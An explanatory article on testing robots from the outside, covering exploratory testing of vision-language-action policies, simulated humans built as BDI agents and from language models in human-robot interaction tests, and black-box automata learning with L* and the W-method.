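# Exploratory Testing of Intelligent Robots Without Access to Their Implementation

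## What does it mean to explore a robot's behaviour from the outside?

A growing number of robots run on a *policy*, a program that has learned from recorded examples how to turn sensor readings and instructions into movements. One common kind is the *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, usually a single large neural network. It takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs robot actions. The cameras take a picture, the network computes the next short stretch of motion from the picture and the instruction, the arm moves, and the loop repeats. One run from the starting pose until the task ends or time runs out is a *rollout*.

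Nobody has written into such a network what the arm should do if the plate is missing, so the practical way to find out what it will do is to take the plate away and watch. Exploratory testing from the outside consists of many such trials. The tester uses each result to help choose the next trial, and cannot see the robot's code, architecture or weights (the millions or billions of numbers in the network set during training). The method and most of its vocabulary come from ordinary software testing.

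### The parts of a test

*Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura et al., 2026), a survey of 247 papers on robot testing, follows the international testing standards in dividing a test case into four parts. The *precondition* is the state of the robot and its surroundings before the test starts. The *test input* is the command or stimulus the robot then receives. The *expected outcome* is what the robot should do, and the *postcondition* is the state that it and its surroundings should be in afterwards. In the survey's example, a restaurant robot stands in the kitchen with its map loaded and receives the coordinates of Table 3. It should drive there without hitting anyone or exceeding 0.8 metres per second, and finish within 0.3 metres of the table.

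For example, a robot arm is on a workbench with a bowl and a plate in front of it. It has one camera overhead and another on its wrist. The precondition covers the arm's starting pose, the positions of the bowl and plate, the lighting, and whether both cameras work. The input is the instruction to put the bowl on the plate and the stream of camera images. The arm should lift the bowl and set it down without knocking anything over, and at the end the bowl should sit upright on the plate with the gripper clear of it.

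A *scenario* consists of the scene, sensor conditions, starting pose and instruction. A *perturbation* is a controlled change to a scenario, such as dimming a lamp or moving a camera two centimetres to the left. The *test oracle* is the person, rule or program that determines whether the robot behaved correctly. The restaurant robot's speed can be checked against a limit, but whether a bowl resting half over the rim of the plate is correctly placed is a matter of opinion.

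Testers also differ in how much of the robot's inner workings they can see. In *white-box* testing, they read the program and choose tests based on its structure, for instance so that every line runs at least once. In *black-box* testing, they use only what goes into the robot and what the robot does. In *grey-box* testing, they have a partial view of the inside, such as an error log.

Even a little inside information can change the diagnosis. GRASP Lab's *Evaluating π0 in the Wild*, a 2025 account from the University of Pennsylvania, describes more than 300 trials of a VLA named π0 on an arm with a side camera and a wrist camera. The arm sometimes froze in the middle of a task. From the error messages, the lab learned that some freezes happened when the network put out a malformed action and the surrounding software replaced it with no motion. The lab suspected that unfamiliar instructions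 caused other freezes, which look much the same on video.

The standards use "black-box" a little more broadly, to include tests derived from a written specification. A VLA often has no specification beyond the instruction itself, so the tester has to rely on the observed behaviour and a general idea of what a sensible robot would do.

### Exploring and following a script

Cem Kaner, a software-testing specialist, coined the term "exploratory testing" in the 1980s. The fuller definition dates from 2006, when a group of testers debated it at two meetings but did not all agree. In Kaner's account, each tester is free to keep making their work more valuable, and is responsible for doing so. The tester learns about the product, designs tests, runs them and interprets the results as "mutually supportive activities that run in parallel throughout the project".

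In scripted testing, one person designs a test early, when people understand the product least, and writes down the steps and the expected result. Someone else then runs it many times. Kaner (2006) objected in *The Nature of Exploratory Testing* that a script, by fixing what the tester looks at, also fixes which bugs the tester will miss. Kaner argued that scripts suit factories because the design is settled and inspectors check every copy for the same known defects. Software testing examines the design itself, and a design fault affects every copy. A robot policy is also a design, so if one arm sets its bowl down on the bare table, other arms with the same weights will probably do so in the same situation.

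One story from that keynote shows how systematic exploration can be. A Telenova office telephone system kept crashing at a stockbroker's on busy days. The engineers were mystified because they had already tested every line and branch of the code. The fault appeared only in long sequences of events, when the system accumulated more than the twenty records of calls on hold that its memory had room for. The company fixed the fault but suspected there were more like it, so it built a simulator that sent the system long random chains of events, as if from 100 phones. Programmers added probes to the code that printed an alert when something looked wrong. After each run, people tried to reproduce the failures and fixed what they could. Once the logs were almost clean, they directed the simulator at another group of features.

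Kaner calls this a classic example of exploratory testing, although a machine generated the events and the programmers had the code open. A test can be exploratory without being black-box, or black-box without being exploratory, because "exploratory" describes how the next test is chosen and "black-box" describes what the tester can see.

Exploration is also a matter of degree. Kaner allows that testing can be partly scripted and partly exploratory. James Bach, who worked on the definition with Kaner, went further. According to a timeline from his consultancy, Satisfice, the firm dropped the term "exploratory testing" from its method in 2015 on the ground that all testing is exploratory to some degree.

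Robotics researchers mostly compare policies using fixed benchmarks, in which many laboratories run the same tasks in the same scenes with the same scoring. To keep success rates comparable, testers cannot adapt later runs to what they learned from earlier ones. *RoboArena* (2025) relaxes some of these constraints. Its evaluators, spread over many sites, choose their own scenes and tasks, run two policies without knowing which is which, and report which did better and why. The main product is still a ranking, whereas an explorer who saw a policy fail would keep investigating that failure to try to find its cause.

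### A session with the bowl and the plate

Suppose a tester has one afternoon with the bowl arm and knows nothing about its policy. Five rollouts in the ordinary scene all succeed, giving the tester a baseline.

The tester then slides the plate 15 centimetres to the left. The arm picks up the bowl and lowers it onto the bare wood where the plate used to be. Either the arm follows the same path whatever is in view, or the camera does not pick up the plate properly in its new place. In the overhead picture, glare from a lamp has whitened the left side of the bench, which could be hiding the plate. The tester turns the lamp away and leaves the plate where it is, and now the arm lowers the bowl onto the plate. The plate's position does affect where the arm puts the bowl, provided the camera picks up the plate.

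A scripted test might end there, with a note about glare. But in the failed run, the arm oddly kept going when it could not detect the plate, so the tester takes the plate off the bench. In all three trials, the arm puts the bowl down at the old spot and withdraws as though the job were done.

If the arm completes its usual task without a plate, it may also do so against instructions. The tester puts the plate back, lays a napkin beside it and asks for the bowl on the napkin. The arm puts the bowl on the plate, and does the same when the tester types a string of random letters. The words now seem to have no effect, so the tester tries to disprove this. When the tester adds a cup and asks for the cup on the plate, the arm takes the cup.

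The words do affect which object the arm picks up, but they seem to have much less effect on where it puts the object down, at least with these few objects on this bench. This is a narrow, checkable suspicion that nobody could have written into a test plan that morning. The tester would want more destinations, more repeats and a few runs with the wrist camera covered before reporting it.

The results in this session are invented, but GRASP Lab got similar ones in real tests. The people there improvised tasks, moved cameras and tried to think of awkward cases. When they typed nonsense, the arm picked up marker pens, which make up 16.67% of the objects in the data from π0's last round of training. With a toy toilet, the instruction "Close the toilet" never worked, but "Close the white lid of the toilet" always did.

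They also covered the cameras, running four trials per condition. With both cameras clear, the arm put a pink object into a bowl all four times. With the wrist camera covered throughout, it froze every time. With the side camera covered partway through, it succeeded twice. If covering the wrist camera made no difference, all four failures would fall in the covered trials by chance only once in 70 such comparisons. For the side camera, both failures would fall in the covered trials by chance about once in five. These few trials are decent evidence that the policy needs its wrist camera. It is less clear how much it needs the side camera at the start of a task, because that camera was not covered until partway through. Covering it from the start would be the natural next test.

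### Why even the builders test this way

GRASP Lab chose to study π0 largely from the outside, although the company that made it, Physical Intelligence, had released its code and weights. Buyers of commercial robots seldom have that choice. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Lost Between Mind, Model Collaboration, and Motion* that these robots typically offer only a black-box interface, with the step from language to action hidden in proprietary components. Often a large language model on a server interprets the request, and separate software on the robot carries it out. A firm that assembles a product from such parts may have nearly as little access to their inner workings as its customers do.

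Even full access to a robot's implementation does not guarantee that one can explain its behaviour. Schiaffonati (2022), in *Explorative Experiments*, contrasts two ways of building an intelligent machine. In the older way, a designer writes down a model of the relevant part of the world, such as the pieces and legal moves of chess, and can correct it when the machine goes wrong. With machine learning, the designer chooses only a family of models, and a program fits the actual one to data. Schiaffonati argues that the result is a black box even to its designer. One can print out every weight in the bowl arm's policy, but no single line deals with missing plates.

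The surroundings add another difficulty. Schiaffonati describes a team of rescue robots searching a building after a gas leak. They can have long-range sensors and move slowly, or short-range sensors and move fast. The better choice depends on the building, and no existing theory lets the designers work it out before the robots go in. The designers could test both options in simulation, but it is often unclear which results will carry over to the real world.

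### Experimenting without a theory

In *Entering New Fields*, Steinle (1997) describes "exploratory experimentation" as what researchers do when they have no theory, and sometimes not even a settled set of concepts. Many of Steinle's examples come from early work on electricity and magnetism by people such as Ampère and Faraday. Elliott (2007), in *Varieties of Exploratory Experimentation in Nanotoxicology*, identifies four traits in Steinle's account. The experimenter varies the conditions systematically, looks for regularities (often of an if-then kind), frequently needs new or revised concepts to state them, and tries to reduce the set-up to the conditions necessary for the effect.

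The afternoon with the bowl was a small example of most of this. "If no plate is in view, the bowl goes to the usual spot" is an if-then regularity. The tester first asked whether the arm follows instructions, then had to split that into one question about the object and one about the destination.

Amigoni and Schiaffonati brought the idea to robotics in *Explorative Experiments in Autonomous Robotics*. They wanted to describe what roboticists do when they say they are running experiments, because it did not look much like a textbook *controlled experiment*, in which the researcher states a hypothesis, has a fairly exact idea of the possible outcomes, and varies chosen factors while keeping confounding ones out. They reviewed 11 papers that had won cognitive-robotics awards at two large conferences between 2010 and 2015, and found it hard to place any of the work squarely in that category.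 Eleven papers is a small sample, though award-winning papers are probably among the more careful ones.

They more often found what they named the *explorative experiment*, an investigation of what a robot can do and how it interacts with its surroundings in the absence of a proper theory. It tests an artefact built for a purpose, not a general theory, and aims to probe the artefact's possibilities and limits and improve it step by step. The people who design the robot often run the experiments too. Experimenters gain some of their control over the relevant factors only after the robot is in its environment, as they begin to see which factors matter. The term "explorative" was chosen over "exploratory" to avoid the philosophers' debate about how far experiments depend on theory, since the concern was with systems too complicated for a theory-led approach.

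A robot's purpose affects what a result means. A robot can do its job well or badly, whereas an electron, as Schiaffonati later put it, cannot be good or bad. Every observation of the bowl arm therefore involves judging how well the arm does its job, a judgement Faraday did not have to make about what he studied.

Outside testers usually have not designed the robots they test, which is probably an advantage. Amigoni and Schiaffonati concede that people who test their own robots lack the independence that classical method requires. They also concede that explorative experiments are hard to repeat, which could lead people to interpret them too optimistically.

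### How much of this robot testers report

Exploratory testing of robots rarely appears in the research literature under that name. Chur and colleagues sorted the papers they reviewed by the technique used to design the tests, and counted 47 on black-box techniques, 41 on testing in the field, 8 on fuzzing (which gives a system large numbers of random inputs) and 2 on white-box techniques. They cite only one paper on experience-based testing, the category in which the standards put exploratory testing. That paper, by Amigoni and Schiaffonati, analyses other people's experiments and does not itself test a robot.

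Yet the same survey describes robot testing as often ad hoc, with developers drawing on their own experience to come up with difficult cases. Most likely, roboticists explore all the time but seldom write it up as a method. The survey would not count a paper that reports "experiments" on a new gripper as exploratory, however freely its authors improvised, so the count of one reflects what people call their work more than how they do it. The sorting also involved a good deal of judgement. When two of the researchers independently screened the same papers, they agreed on half of them by title and 71% by abstract before discussing the rest.

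Chur and colleagues regard ad hoc testing as a weakness, because without systematic coverage nobody can tell whether a robot has been tested enough. Kaner would answer that a systematic list of tests makes people miss things. The criticism applies most strongly to exploration that leaves no record. If the tester in the bowl session writes down each scenario, how many rollouts it got and what happened, somebody else can repeat the session and challenge its findings.

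Beyond such notes, a tester can build a *behavioural test model*, a simplified description made without access to the robot's internals that helps to choose the next test or judge the last one. A model of the surroundings describes what people and things near the robot might do, such as a diner reaching for the plate just as the bowl comes down. A model of the robot's responses records which inputs lead to which behaviour, as the rule about the missing plate does. A model of failures describes the conditions under which the robot fails. For example, *VoxelSBFL* (2026) divides the space around an arm into small cubes and uses recorded movements to identify which cubes the arm tends to pass through when it fails.

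## How can a model of people and surroundings generate tests?

A tester can slide a plate across a bench in a few seconds, but it is much harder to have a person reach for the plate safely, at the same speed every time, just as the bowl comes down. Testers therefore often use simulated people. The robot's program runs in a simulator, where a second program makes a simulated person speak to the robot, reach towards it or wander off. Simulated sensors register the person's movements and the robot reacts to the readings, so the tester doesn't send data to the robot directly.

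From 2015 to 2019, a group at the University of Bristol and the Bristol Robotics Laboratory worked out in detail how simulated people can generate tests. The group's robots ran short, hand-written programs, so the studies are dated by 2026 standards, but they still show the parts of the method more clearly than most later work.

### A robot, a person and four table legs

In the group's main example, a person assembles a table with help from BERT2, a humanoid torso with two arms. The person asks aloud for a table leg. BERT2 picks one up, holds it out and gives a signal. The person says they are ready, and BERT2 then checks three sensors to see whether the person is looking at the leg, has a hand near it and is pulling on it. If all three readings are positive, BERT2 should let go. Otherwise it should keep hold of the leg and then discard it. BERT2 gives up if it waits too long, and the person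 can also get bored and drop out.

Random actions seldom get far in this routine, because the person has to do several things in the right order and on time. Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder (2016), in *Model-Based Testing, Using Belief-Desire-Intentions Agents, of Control Code for Robots*, therefore made the simulated person a *belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent*. This is a program organised around three lists: the facts it currently treats as true (beliefs), its goals (desires), and the plans it has started to carry out (intentions). It is based on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people reason about what to do. A programmer writes a library of plans, each with a condition, and the agent runs a plan when its condition holds.

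In the paper's example, the simulated person has the goal of activating the robot, but the plan for doing so applies only if the person holds the belief "leg2". At first the person lacks this belief and does nothing. A supervising program then adds it, and the person asks for a leg. Another agent, which stands in for the robot's own program, repeats a waiting loop until the request switches it to its plan for grabbing a leg. Other beliefs make the person ask for up to four legs, look away from one of them, or get bored.

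### From a list of actions to a moving head

The supervising program runs all the agents together and records the plans they carry out. The group then deletes the robot's part, because the real robot program will supply that in the simulator. This leaves an *abstract test*, a list of things for the person to do in order, with hardly any positions or durations. A second stage fills these in, mostly by drawing random values from permitted ranges, and the result is a *concrete test* that the simulator can run. Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder (2016), in *Intelligent Agent-Based Stimulation for Testing Robotic Software in Human-Robot Interactions*, give this example:

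| Abstract action | Concrete version |
|---|---|
| Ask for a leg | Say the first voice command for 5 seconds |
| Wait for the robot's signal | Wait for up to 60 seconds |
| Tell the robot you are ready | Say the second voice command for 2 seconds |
| Look at the leg | Move the head to an offset of 0.1 to 0.2, a distance of 0.5 to 0.6 and an angle of 15 to 40 |

The units in the last row are presumably metres and degrees. One draw might put the head 0.52 metres away at 18 degrees, and the next 0.58 metres away at 37 degrees, so the tester can generate as many concrete tests from one abstract test as they have time to run.

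The values can change the outcome. *Systematic and Realistic Testing in Simulation of Control Code for Robots* (Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues, 2015), an earlier study of a single handover, used 20 concrete versions of a sequence in which the person looks, reaches and pulls correctly. The robot released the object in 17 of them and ran out of time in three. With shorter time limits and 20 new versions, it released the object only twice.

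Working in two stages also keeps the problem manageable, because the generator would have to search far more combinations if it looked for the right order of actions and the right head angle at the same time.

### Agents, automata and chance

Before turning to BDI agents, the group used *timed automata*. A timed automaton is a diagram of states, such as "waiting" and "holding out a leg", with arrows between them and clocks that limit when each move can happen. The tester writes a logical statement, such as "the robot reaches a certain place within a minute". A program called a model checker then searches the diagrams for a sequence of steps that makes the statement true. Removing the robot's steps from that sequence leaves an abstract test.

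Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder (2016), in *Model-based Test Generation for Robotic Software*, compared both kinds of model with a pseudorandom generator, which builds a sequence of actions chosen at random from a list and can reproduce it later. Each method supplied 160 concrete tests of the table task. One of the main measures was code coverage, the share of lines in the robot's 264-line program that ran at least once. The BDI tests quickly reached 92%, the highest coverage possible. The BDI model also took about 6 hours to build, compared with 10.5 for the automata.

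The failures are less flattering to the BDI agents. This table shows how many of each method's 160 tests caught the robot breaking a rule:

| Rule | Pseudorandom | Timed automata | BDI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide within the time limit | 4 | 50 | 16 |
| Release the leg if the person is ready | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Keep hold of it if the person is not ready | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Do not close the hand when the person is too close | 31 | 2 | 4 |

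The group concluded that the BDI tests were the most effective at finding violations, because only they caught the robot breaking the rule about keeping hold of the leg. That conclusion rests on two failures, and both would have come from the BDI tests about one time in nine if all three methods had been equally likely to produce them. The automata found three times as many late decisions, and the crudest method, random testing, found by far the most cases of the hand closing too near the person. A simulated person who acts at random ignores the routine, so they are probably more likely to have a hand in the way at the wrong moment. Araiza-Illan and colleagues had already noted in 2015 that unconstrained random tests can produce scenarios the engineer has not foreseen.

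But simulated people who act at random miss other faults. In the 2015 study, the robot hit the simulated person at more than 250 millimetres per second in one of four tests generated from timed automata. It never did so in 200 random tests, in which the person never combined looking, reaching and pulling. The robot's hand exceeded that speed at some point in every test in the comparison. The group addressed this design fault in its later simulator by adding speed limits.

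The 2016 comparison included a second robot, TIAGo, which brings food to a person with limited mobility in a flat shared with a small dog. TIAGo's program should stop it when anything comes within 20 centimetres. In simulation the dog and the robot collided anyway, and the robot fell over and could not get up. The BDI tests again covered the most code (86%), but this fault was so easy to trigger that all three methods exposed it.

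### Letting a program choose the beliefs

Someone still had to choose which beliefs to give the simulated person. The table task has 38 to choose from. Four set the number of legs to ask for, two set whether the person gets bored, and the other 32 cover the eight combinations of gaze, hand position and pull for each of four legs. That makes about 275 billion possible sets, most of which don't produce interesting tests.

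Araiza-Illan and colleagues used *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries out choices and gradually favours those that earn more reward. Theirs keeps a score Q(p, b) for choosing belief b when the agents have just carried out plan p. After each choice it updates the score:

Q(p, b) ← (1 − α) Q(p, b) + α [r + γ max Q(p′, b′)]

Here r is the reward, and max Q(p′, b′) is the best score available at the next step. α sets how far a new result shifts the old score, and γ sets how much later rewards count. A run earned 100 points if it triggered as many of the agents' plans as any run had, and lost 100 if it triggered too few.

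The scores settled after about 300 iterations, which took three hours, and the group extracted 134 tests. This is weak evidence of success, because the group also cut α by 10% at every iteration. After 100 iterations, a new result could move a score less than 1/30,000 as far as at the start, so the scores would have settled whatever the program had learned. The code coverage is stronger evidence, because the tests reached the same maximum as tests from hand-picked beliefs, with much less human effort.

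The learned tests were no better at finding faults. The robot's hand closed too near the person in 11 of the 134 learned tests, 12 of the 138 tests from hand-picked beliefs, and 20 of the 100 purely random tests. The learner received points for triggering plans but no extra points for failures, unlike the searches that use past failures to choose the next test.

### Without the robot's code

In the BDI studies, the group built the robot's stand-in agent from the robot's own code, reducing 264 statements to 12 plans, and used coverage of that code to judge the tests. A black-box tester can't do either without the code. For a VLA, code coverage would be little use even if the tester had the code. A neural network carries out much the same calculations whatever the camera shows, so a single rollout would run nearly every line.

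A tester without access to the robot's code can keep the simulated person and the dog unchanged, because their plans depend only on the task, but must replace or omit the stand-in for the robot. The tester could write a new stand-in from the task instructions, describing what a sensible helper would do, or infer one from the robot's recorded responses. The tester could also omit the stand-in and let the simulated person react to the real program as it runs. In 2016 Araiza-Illan and colleagues still computed every test before the simulation started, but they expected that robots that learn would need tests generated during the run.

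Testers can also replace code coverage with coverage of behaviour. The same study sorted the possible combinations of human and robot behaviour into 14 groups, such as "the person asks for three legs and gets bored, and the robot times out". An observer can fill in most of such a list from a recording. The BDI agents and the automata both reached all 14, while the pseudorandom tests reached 11, so a model of the person still helps by this measure, though by less.

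The two stages also work without access to code. In *Using Large Language Models for Black-Box Testing of FMU-Based Simulations*, a 2026 paper on packaged simulation components, a language model writes the test goals and abstract plans. An expert removes unrealistic goals, and a sampling program fills in the numbers.

*An Agency-Directed Approach to Test Generation for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2019) uses BDI pedestrians to generate tests without using any of the vehicle's code. A simulated car drives down a straight road at 9 metres per second. A test succeeds if a pedestrian steps out between 1.33 and 2.33 seconds ahead of the car, close enough that it must react but far enough away that it can avoid a collision. With three pedestrians moving at random, 42.7% of 1,000 tests succeeded. When the pedestrians walked along the pavement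 and crossed as the car came within range, 85.5% succeeded. A more complex version, in which only the nearest pedestrian crossed, needed almost three times as much code, and 71.7% of its tests succeeded.

The result shows that pedestrians with a simple purpose can bring about a chosen situation twice as often as aimless ones. The study didn't test whether they also find more faults, since its car never brakes or turns and nobody judged its response. BERT2's closing hand is a reason to doubt that they would.

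### Language models write the people

Writing plans by hand limits how many kinds of simulated people a tester can create. More recently, researchers have used language models for much of this work.

*Vision Language Model-based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) is the closest successor to the Bristol experiments. The researchers tested a wheeled warehouse robot from the Spanish company PAL Robotics, which navigates with conventional route-planning software. The tester labels a map of the simulated warehouse and lays a grid over it. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which can read images as well as text, describes a scene in words, assigns jobs to two workers, and turns each job into a path from one grid point to the next. A pedestrian simulator then moves the workers along these paths. After each run, the model receives the recorded positions and revises the paths,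 up to four times per scene. For comparison, the researchers also ran the system without this feedback or any memory of earlier scenes.

When the aim was to cause collisions, feedback made the simulated workers cause far more of them on a route that passes close to boxes. The average number of times the robot collided with a person rose from 0.7 to 8.0, and its average distance from the nearest object fell from 1.95 to 0.39 metres. On another route, collisions barely changed, from 1.2 to 1.3.

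Feedback also made the written scenes more varied in all 15 combinations of route and goal. The recorded movements became more varied in only seven, and in none of the five where the goal was a collision. The model wrote different scenes in which people walked in similar ways, so a tester who judged variety from the descriptions would overestimate how varied the movements were. Wu and colleagues also report that the guided version covered fewer rare edge cases and missed some that the unguided version had found.

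Simulated people can also talk to a robot and react to what it does. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) simulates three households and three special settings for a week each, with 750 scored episodes. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, writes the plot, dialogue, likely reactions and scoring rules, and human reviewers check them. A smaller model plays the residents during each episode. In one episode, a young child, Lily, mistakes a cup of wine for juice and asks the robot for it. If the robot tells her it is wine, she asks for water. If it puts the cup away and offers fruit, she protests. If it hands her the cup, she takes it.

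Of the models that Kim and colleagues used to control the robot, GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 83.5% of the episodes, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed 82.0%. All the leading models did worst when several people wanted different things. Averaged over six models, the pass rate was 87.4% for remembering people's habits and preferences but 66.1% for keeping track of what each person knew or believed. For example, one resident might ask for an apple after another has had it thrown away, and the robot should explain that the apple is gone. A test without people would not reveal this weakness. Because the simulator itself carries out commands such as "pick up", these results measure the robot's judgement but not how well it moves. LUDIUS is also a fixed benchmark, although an explorer could use the same kind of residents to follow up a failure.

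### People nobody thought of

A simulated person can do only what its author or generator can represent. BERT2's partner can ask, wait, look, reach, pull and get bored, but no choice among the 38 beliefs will make it trip over the table, hand a leg back or let a colleague take over halfway through.

Language models widen the range of simulated people's behaviour less than one might expect, partly because researchers restrict the models to keep the tests repeatable. In Kim and colleagues' runs with the two highest-scoring models, 84% of the residents' responses came from the list of prepared reactions, 10% were new and 6% were silence. *HODAgent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated customer across 164 test cases. The customer can change their mind while a humanoid robot is already on its way, but a fixed workflow determines what they may do at each point, and their personality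 affects only how they word it.

Giving the model complete freedom would not necessarily produce realistic people. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) ran an experiment with 30 people and with GPT-4o, and found signs of bias and a lack of depth that kept GPT-4o from imitating the people accurately. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), which is about software assistants, notes that researchers usually invent the personalities of simulated users without basing them on how real people vary. Neither study involved robots, but language models are unlikely to imitate people's movements better than their writing.

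The robot can also do something for which the simulated person has no response. In one LUDIUS episode, the robot took an object from a resident before the script had the resident put it down. The simulator stopped with an error on all three attempts, and Kim and colleagues counted the episode as a failure. A tester would want to know what happens after a robot takes something out of a person's hands, but the simulation could not show this.

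## What can be inferred about a robot from its inputs and outputs alone?

A tester who can't read a robot's code can build a model of the robot from its responses to inputs, usually a *finite-state machine*. Such a machine is always in one of a limited number of states. Each input makes it produce an output and either change state or stay in the same one.

Most work on this problem uses *Mealy machines*. Frohme (2019), in *Active Automata Learning with Adaptive Distinguishing Sequences*, defines them by two functions. If the machine is in state s and receives input i, δ(s, i) is its next state and λ(s, i) is its output. The tester sees the inputs and outputs but not the state, and has to work out how many states there are and how they connect.

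### Learning a robot with three states

Suppose a robot packs bowls into boxes of three and has a single button. Each press makes it pack one bowl, and on every third press it also pushes the full box away. The tester doesn't know this and can't see into the box. After each press, the tester writes down "pack" or "push".

In 1987 Dana Angluin published L*, a procedure that reconstructs such a machine from the answers to two kinds of question. For a *membership query*, the procedure resets the robot, sends it a sequence of inputs and records what it does. In Angluin's original setting, the answer was whether a string of symbols was a member of a set. For an *equivalence query*, the procedure asks a *teacher* whether a proposed machine, the *hypothesis*, behaves exactly like the real one. The teacher must either confirm the hypothesis or supply a sequence on which the two differ.

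The results go into an *observation table*. Each row is a history of inputs, and each column is a follow-up test. Two histories count as the same state until a follow-up test gives different outputs for them.

The table starts with one history (no presses) and one follow-up (a single press). The robot packs in response. The tester then tries the same follow-up after one press to find out which state a press leads to, and the robot packs again. The two rows match, so the hypothesis has one state, in which the robot packs at every press.

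The teacher points out that three presses end in a push. L* now adds rows for one, two and three presses. The rows for zero and one press still match, because the robot packs next in both cases. But one press later they turn into the rows for one and two presses, which differ. Histories that lead to the same state can't have different futures, so L* adds a follow-up that separates them, "press twice":

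| Presses so far | Response to one more press | Last response if pressed twice more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | pack | pack |
| 1 | pack | push |
| 2 | push | pack |
| 3 | pack | pack |
| 4 | pack | push |

The rows for zero and three presses are now identical, and so are those for one and four. That leaves three different rows, so the new hypothesis has three states in a cycle. If the row for three presses had matched none of the earlier ones, the hypothesis would have had a fourth state. This time the teacher confirms the hypothesis.

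The tester has found out, without looking inside any box, that the boxes hold three bowls. But the result depends on a teacher who already knew how the robot works, and a tester with a real robot has no such teacher.

### Why no set of tests can confirm a hypothesis

Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, argue that testing can't completely replace the teacher. If the longest test in a finite set has N inputs, a robot could behave exactly like the hypothesis for the first N inputs and differently after that, and it would still pass every test. For example, if the packing robot jams on press 1,001, a tester who always stops at 1,000 won't find the fault.

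In a 1956 paper on thought experiments with sequential machines, Edward Moore proved that for any machine and any experiment on it, there are other machines that would have given the same results, even though a different experiment could tell them apart. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrates this with a light that has two buttons. After someone has pressed the buttons for an hour, button 1 seems to turn the light on and button 0 seems to turn it off. A second machine behaves the same way unless someone presses button 1 four times in a row.

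Another of Moore's theorems explains why L* needs a reset before each query. *Inexhaustible uncertainty*, a text on the University of Auckland's website, describes a machine in which, for every pair of states, some experiment can tell them apart, yet no experiment can determine which state the machine started in. Any first input sends two of the possible starting states to the same state, and no later input can tell those two apart.

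Resetting the bowl arm in the earlier example means putting the bowl, the plate and the arm back where they started. Anything the tester can't restore, such as a motor's temperature, carries over from one query to the next.

### A guarantee with a condition

In practice, testers replace the equivalence query with a finite *test suite*, a set of input sequences on which they compare the robot with the hypothesis. They can draw the sequences at random, which supports a statistical claim about the remaining errors. Or they can construct the sequences so that passing proves the robot and the hypothesis equivalent, provided the robot isn't too complicated.

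The classic way to construct a test suite is the *W-method*, which M. P. Vasilevskii (1973) and T. S. Chow (1978) developed independently. The tester has a hypothesis with n states and assumes that the robot has at most m states. If that assumption is correct and the robot passes the whole suite, it will match the hypothesis on every input sequence, of any length.

Each test has a beginning, a middle and an end. The beginnings lead to every state of the hypothesis and try every input there once. The middles are all possible input sequences of length 0 to m − n, long enough to reach any extra states the robot may have. The ends are sequences that tell the hypothesis's states apart, to check that the robot has arrived in the right one. Chow called the set of ends W, which gave the method its name. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues, 2026) counts the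 last input of the beginning as part of the middle, which then runs to length m − n + 1, but the tests are the same.

Two presses are enough to tell the packing robot's three states apart, since the responses are pack-pack, pack-push or push-pack, depending on the state. If the tester is sure that the robot has no more than three states, the whole test suite is a single run of five presses. Four presses would be too few, because a robot that pushes on the third, fifth and seventh presses, and so on, also has three states and gives the same first four responses. If the robot could have up to 100 states, the run would need only 102 presses, because with one button there is only one way to continue.

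With more inputs, the sequences branch. For k inputs, the number of middles is

1 + k + k² + … + k^(m − n).

Suppose a greeting robot has five commands: wave, nod, bow, point and turn. Then k = 5, and if m − n = 4, there are 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781 middles.

The tester's hypothesis has one state, in which each command always produces its own gesture. The real controller is faulty. It counts consecutive waves and swings the arm too far from the fifth onwards, until another command resets the count to zero. Keeping this count takes five states, so m − n must be at least 4.

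If the hypothesis has only one state, the tests don't need endings that tell states apart. The suite then consists of all sequences of up to m − n + 1 commands. The tester only has to run the longest sequences, because every shorter one is the start of a longer one.

| Extra states allowed (m − n) | Middles | Runs needed | Finds the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | No |
| 1 | 6 | 25 | No |
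| 2 | 31 | 125 | No |
| 3 | 156 | 625 | No |
| 4 | 781 | 3,125 | Yes, in one run |
| 5 | 3,906 | 15,625 | Yes |

A tester who assumes the robot has at most three extra states watches 625 flawless runs and concludes that it is correct. The theorem is sound, but the robot has more states than the tester assumed, and the tester can't tell this from the 625 results. Allowing for four extra states takes 3,125 runs, or about 52 hours at one minute per run. Allowing for ten would take about 93 years.

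The W-method uses a lot of commands to find this particular fault: 15,625 across 3,125 runs. About the same number of commands, divided into 780 random runs of 20, would have a 96% chance of including five waves in a row. Telenova also used long random chains to look for more faults in its telephone system. But random runs are unlikely to find a fault when its trigger is long and specific. Moore described machines that work like combination locks, and a random attempt at a ten-command code on the greeting robot would succeed about once in ten million tries.

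There is also some evidence that the systematic suites are useful when the bound is wrong. Vaandrager and Melse cite experiments in which Hübner and colleagues planted bugs in a speed monitor and an airbag controller. The W-method's suites detected faults considerably better than conventional random testing, even when the faulty program was outside the guarantee's range.

### Where could the bound come from?

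Vaandrager and Melse write that in a black-box setting there is "typically no sensible way" to keep the assumed number of states small. Each yes-or-no variable added to a program can double the number of states, so adding ten may multiply it by 1,024. The problem is worse for recurrent neural networks, which pass a summary of the past on to their next step. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues point out in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that these networks store the summary as a list of real numbers, so it can take infinitely many values.

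Vaandrager and Melse therefore assume instead that a tester can reach every state of the robot by going to a state in the hypothesis and then giving at most a few more inputs. They prove that the W-method's suites are also complete under this assumption, which covers far larger machines. For the greeting robot, the same 3,125 runs are enough for any controller in which every state is at most four commands from the start. By their formula, such a controller can have up to 781 states, while the older theorem allowed five. In their own example, a model of an internet server with 55 states and 13 inputs, allowing two extra inputs covers implementations with up to 9,309 states.

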